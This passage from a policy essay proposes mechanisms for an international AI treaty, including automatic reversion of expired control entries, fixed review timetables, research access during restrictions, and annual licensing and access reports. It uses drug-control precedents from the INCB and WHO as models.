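If entries expire automatically, a powerful country could remove one by persuading others to stay away from the vote, or by cutting off the committee's funding so that it could not carry out a review. Expired entries should therefore revert to lighter duties, such as testing and reporting, rather than lapse entirely. The treaty could also allow one six-month extension if the committee had been unable to meet.

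Reviews should follow a fixed timetable. If the committee recommends lighter controls, governments should have to vote on the advice by a set date and give reasons for their decision. That would prevent a repeat of the dronabinol decision. Approved researchers should have access to the capability throughout the restriction, and at least one team should study its benefits and what people lose under the restriction. Otherwise the committee could have little new evidence at its review.

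The Narcotics Board's special reports on the medical supply of controlled drugs are a precedent for reporting on access. The Board issued them in 1989, 1995, 2010, 2015, 2018 and 2022, according to INCB's *Supplement to the Annual Report of the Board for 2022*. The reports made the shortage visible, but they came at irregular intervals and did not end it. Practical guidance was also slow to arrive. WHO published guidelines on balanced drug policies in 2011, fifty years after governments adopted the treaty. A fuller guideline, WHO (2025), followed fourteen years later.

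An AI treaty could require each government to report every year how many people and organisations applied for licences, how many it refused and how long applicants waited, with separate figures for small organisations and foreign applicants. If many qualified applicants waited more than thirty days, the committee would have to reconsider the licence terms.

Application figures would miss people who never applied. In drug control, a low estimate can look like low need when it reflects a shortage of doctors trained and willing to prescribe. The access report should therefore include a survey of hospitals, laboratories and software maintainers that do not have licences, asking whether they knew about the scheme and what had kept them from using it.
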